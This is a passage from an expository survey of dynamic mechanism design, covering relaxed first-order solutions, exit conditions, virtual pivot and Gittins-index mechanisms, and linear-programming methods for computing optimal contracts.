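A fresh draw almost never equals the old state, so the principal could tell from an honest report whether the state had been redrawn or had stayed the same. The solution to the relaxed problem therefore lowers the second action by 1 − s₁ if s₂ = s₁, and leaves it at the efficient level otherwise. For an agent whose first state was 0.8, the second action would be 0.79 in state 0.79 and 0.81 in state 0.81, but only 0.6 in state 0.8.

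No payments can make agents follow this rule, because agents report honestly in the last round only if the action never falls as the state rises. An agent whose state stayed at 0.8 would claim 0.81 instead and get a larger plan at almost the same price as the honest agents there.

Zhang and Zhu note that the first-order approach gives usable rules only under strong assumptions, such as states that evolve independently of the actions, rewards for which a higher state always makes a larger action more valuable, and states that are positively related over time. The failing example satisfies all three but lacks a steady impulse response. In the successful example, the response is always ½, so the markup depends only on the first state and the second action rises smoothly with the second state.

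The relaxed problem is still useful because its profit, 5/24 or about 0.208, is an upper bound on what the principal can earn. She would earn that much if she could see whether the state had carried over. A contract that keeps the first action at 2s₁ − 1 and charges everyone a markup of 0.2 in round 2 earns 0.19. If the markup is instead about 0.25 for agents with low first states and falls to zero as the first state approaches 1, she earns about 0.193. Both contracts pass the check for large lies, so the best contract earns between 0.193 and 0.208.

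### What exit adds

An agent who leaves stops earning rent, so in step 2 the principal has to choose whom to keep as well as what they should do. Suppose that in the successful example, keeping an agent in round 2 costs her 0.02, whatever he does. Let m be his markup, (1 − s₁)/2. An agent in state s₂ brings her at most (s₂ − m)²/2 after rent, so she wants to keep him only if s₂ is at least m + 0.2.

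She can achieve this without an exit payment by adding 0.02 to the charge. The agent then gains (s₂ − m)²/2 − 0.02 from staying, so he leaves in exactly the states where she wants him to. An agent whose first state was 0.8 always stays, one whose first state was 0.5 leaves with probability 0.4, and one whose first state was 0.2 always leaves. Higher claims still lead to larger actions on average, so the rule passes the check for large lies.

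Here the agent's interest in leaving matches the principal's interest in having him leave. When these interests differ, as with costly heavy viewers, the calculation of rents and payments becomes circular again. Zhang and Zhu look for conditions on the task rule alone that avoid this circularity.

Let q(a, v, L) be the slope of the agent's value in state v if he takes action a now, obeys later and leaves after round L. Their *constrained monotone* condition requires, for every pair of states s and ŝ,

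max_L ∫_ŝ^s q(σ(v), v, L) dv ≥ max_L ∫_ŝ^s q(σ(ŝ), v, L) dv.

The left side adds up the slopes between ŝ and s when every agent takes his own action, and the right side adds them up when they all take the action meant for ŝ. With a single round and a reward of s·a, the condition holds exactly when the action never falls as the state rises.

According to Theorem 4, if a rule satisfies this condition, there are payments that make agents obey the rule and leave them indifferent in the exit region. But the theorem also assumes that such payments exist for at least one exit pattern under the same rule, which is most of what the designer wants to find out. Zhang and Zhu use this assumption to guarantee that suitable exit regions exist, but the theorem also depends on it in other ways.

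For example, let the states evolve as in the successful example, but set a₁ = s₁/4 and let the agent buy one unit in round 2 at a price of s₁/2. An honest agent always buys it, since s₂ is never below s₁/2. Under the envelope formula, an agent in state 0.4 pays 0.07 in round 1, and one in state 0.8 receives 0.07. An honest agent in state 0.4 expects 0.22 in total. If he takes the action meant for state 0.8, he gets 0.08 from the larger action, 0.07 from the principal and an average of 0.09 from the chance to buy later, for a total of 0.24. The rule therefore fails, although it satisfies the constrained monotone condition. The limited shock in this example violates Zhang and Zhu's assumption that any state can follow any other, but adding a small chance of a fresh draw would satisfy the assumption without removing the gain from deviating.

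The condition misses this lie because both integrals are negative for agents who overstate their states, so the maximum is at the shortest horizon, which leaves out round 2. If agents are always willing to stay, the designer should set L to the final round on both sides. At these two states, the left side is then −0.26 and the right side −0.24, which reveals the lie.

To show that a rule must satisfy the constrained monotone condition, Zhang and Zhu add the assumption of *maximum-sensitive obedience*, which requires that the agent's best last round also be the one that makes his payoff rise fastest with his state. The slope of his value is then the largest q over all possible last rounds, which the designer can calculate from the task rule without knowing when he will leave. Under this assumption, any rule that payments can make agents obey satisfies the condition (Theorem 5). If agents in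 the exit region are also indifferent, the condition is both necessary and sufficient, again among rules for which suitable payments exist (Proposition 9, which combines Theorems 4 and 5).

Zhang and Zhu call the assumption "fairly stringent" and say that it is hard to characterise in general. If a subscriber's reward is s·a, each further round makes his payoff more sensitive to his state. The assumption therefore holds if it is best for him to stay to the end, but usually fails if he does better by leaving early.

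Whether the assumption holds also depends on how the designer measures the state. If the state is the contractor's cost, the slope of the payoff is −1 for one round of work and −1.5 for two. The assumption then fails if he works both rounds, because the largest slope is −1. If the designer instead defines the state as 1 minus the cost, the slopes are 1 and 1.5 and the assumption holds.

In an example from the paper's supplement, the reward is a linear function of the state plus a function of everyone's actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state plus a term that depends on the actions and the shock. Neither linear function decreases as the state rises. Suppose the reward rises one for one with the state and half of any change in the state carries over to the next round. Over three rounds, the slope of an agent's total reward with respect to its starting state is 1 if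 it participates for one round, 1.5 for two and 1.75 for three. Agents in the exit region are indifferent between leaving and staying, so staying to the end is always one of their best choices, and it has the largest slope.

The assumption therefore holds, but the example avoids the problem that makes the choice of rule difficult. An agent's gain from an action does not depend on his state, so agents in every state rank the menu in the same way. Their rent is the same under every task rule that keeps them to the end, so the principal has no reason to distort any action and can choose the rule with the largest surplus.

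Zhang and Zhu carry out only the first step of the first-order approach and do not solve for the best rule.

### Several agents competing for the same thing

When agents compete, the principal has to weigh all their rents together, and honesty must be each agent's best choice given what the others do. Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2011), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism*, solve this problem for *separable* values, where an agent's value is the product or sum of a part he knows from the start and a part he learns later. For example, an advertiser may know his profit on each sale but learn only gradually how many people who see the advertisement will buy.

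Suppose profits per sale are uniform between $0 and $100 and a publisher has one advertising space:

| | Profit per sale | Sales per 1,000 views | Value of a view | Value after allowing for rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A | $90 | 5 | $0.45 | $0.40 |
| Advertiser B | $60 | 9 | $0.54 | $0.18 |

As in the single sale, the publisher replaces a profit of x with 2x − 100, which gives 80 for A and 20 for B. She then multiplies these by the sales rates and gives the space to A, although B values it more.

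This amounts to maximising a weighted total of the advertisers' values, where each agent's weight depends only on what he knew at the start. A's weight is 80/90 and B's is 20/60. The *virtual pivot mechanism* of Kakade and colleagues applies Bergemann and Välimäki's pivot charges to these weighted values. If the choice did not affect later rounds, A would pay about $0.20 for the view, the lowest value at which he would still win. Each agent also pays at the start for his weight, and a larger payment gives him more weight.

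The method makes the third step much easier because the designer only has to check the first report. Once the weights are in place, the later rounds are a problem of maximising total benefit, and the pivot charges already make honesty the best choice there. Agents report everything they have learned again in each round, so an agent who lied before can return to the truth. As under the original pivot mechanism, honesty and staying are best for each agent after every history, whatever he knows about the others, provided that the others are honest from then on. This guarantee is stronger than the one in the multi-agent benchmark of *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, where agents can refuse only once, after the first state.

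With one buyer, the mechanism becomes a menu. The buyer pays a fee at the start and can then buy one item in each round at a fixed price. Suppose his value is θ·e, where he knows θ from the start, θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and e changes over time. Each item costs the seller γ. After allowing for rent, the item is worth (2θ − 1)·e to her, so she wants to sell when this is at least γ. The buyer makes the same choice if the price is

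p = γθ/(2θ − 1).

| What the buyer knows at the start (θ) | Price in every round |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | No contract |
| 0.6 | 3γ |
| 0.75 | 1.5γ |
| 0.9 | 1.125γ |
| 1 | γ |

Buyers with a higher θ pay a larger fee for a lower price. Kakade and colleagues point out that the price stays constant even if the seller knows that the buyer's values will rise or fall over time. The distortion is also permanent, because θ, which the buyer knows from the start, multiplies his value in every round. In the two-round example, the distortion halves because only half of the first state's effect carries over.

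*An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2018) applies the method to agents who learn about an item only by using it. The seller must weigh the immediate value of giving an agent the item against what they would both learn from another trial. Under the paper's *virtual index mechanism*, she gives each agent a score based only on his own situation and allocates the item to the agent with the highest score.

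This score, the *Gittins index*, is the steady income per round that would make the seller indifferent between taking that income for ever and trying the agent first, with the right to switch to the income later. In the example of the planner with one item to lend, suppose that the rounds never end and a gain next round is worth 0.9 of the same gain now. The agent with a 0.4 chance of valuing the item at 10 then has an index of about 8.7. This is well above the 5 of the agent whose value is certain, so the planner still tries him first. A seller who maximises revenue first multiplies the values by the weights. If the untried agent's weight is ½ and the other's is 1, the untried agent's index falls to about 4.3, which is below 5, so the seller chooses the other agent.

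The seller earns as much as she would if she could observe the agents' private experience. Under separability, a search engine would therefore earn no more by monitoring sales on advertisers' websites. It could charge advertisers per sale without losing revenue if it can commit to a long-term contract.

These results apply only to settings with infinitely many rounds, discounting and independent agents. The mechanisms use no exit payments because the principal never needs an agent to leave later. Kakade and colleagues give examples with non-separable values in which solving the relaxed problem does not lead to the best mechanism.

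### Computing the best rule

If the relaxed solution fails and values are not separable, the designer can replace the intervals of states and actions with a finite grid and solve the problem by computer. With one agent, this gives a *linear program*, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The variables are the payments and the probabilities of each action after each sequence of reports. The constraints require honesty and participation, and they cover agents who have already lied and may lie again. This method does not require smoothness, and it checks large lies directly. In the failing example, a fine grid would show roughly where the best profit lies between 0.193 and 0.208.

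The number of possible report sequences grows quickly with the number of rounds, which makes the best rule hard to compute. With ten possible states, there are 100 sequences over two rounds and ten billion over ten. In *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021), Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer use a linear program for a principal and one agent when actions can affect future states in any way. For a fixed number of rounds, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It works with or without payments and under several participation constraints. They prove that when the number of rounds can grow, even approximating the principal's best payoff to within a certain constant factor is computationally hard. If the agent cares only about the current round, however, the time grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

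The right to leave is much easier to handle when the agent has no private information. Suppose a principal can give an agent a job with a payoff of 3 for her and −1 for him. In the next round, she can choose an option that gives her 2 and him nothing, or one that gives each of them 1. There are no payments, and the relationship ends if he leaves. If she plans each round separately, she will choose the option that gives her 2 in the last round. The agent foresees this and refuses the job, so she gets nothing. If she commits in advance to the other option, he stays and she gets 4 in total. Her best choice in the last round therefore depends on what she had to promise earlier.

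*Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Yu Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) studies this problem over many rounds with a state that changes randomly. The principal chooses every action, and the agent decides only whether to continue. The paper gives an algorithm that finds a plan within any chosen error ε of the best one, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022), by the same authors, gives an algorithm that finds the exact best plan in polynomial time for any finite number of rounds. With infinitely many rounds and discounting, it gets within ε of the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in log(1/ε), so each extra decimal place of accuracy adds only a modest amount of work. The contrast with the hardness result suggests that planning over many rounds is hard mainly because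 of the agent's private information, not his right to leave.
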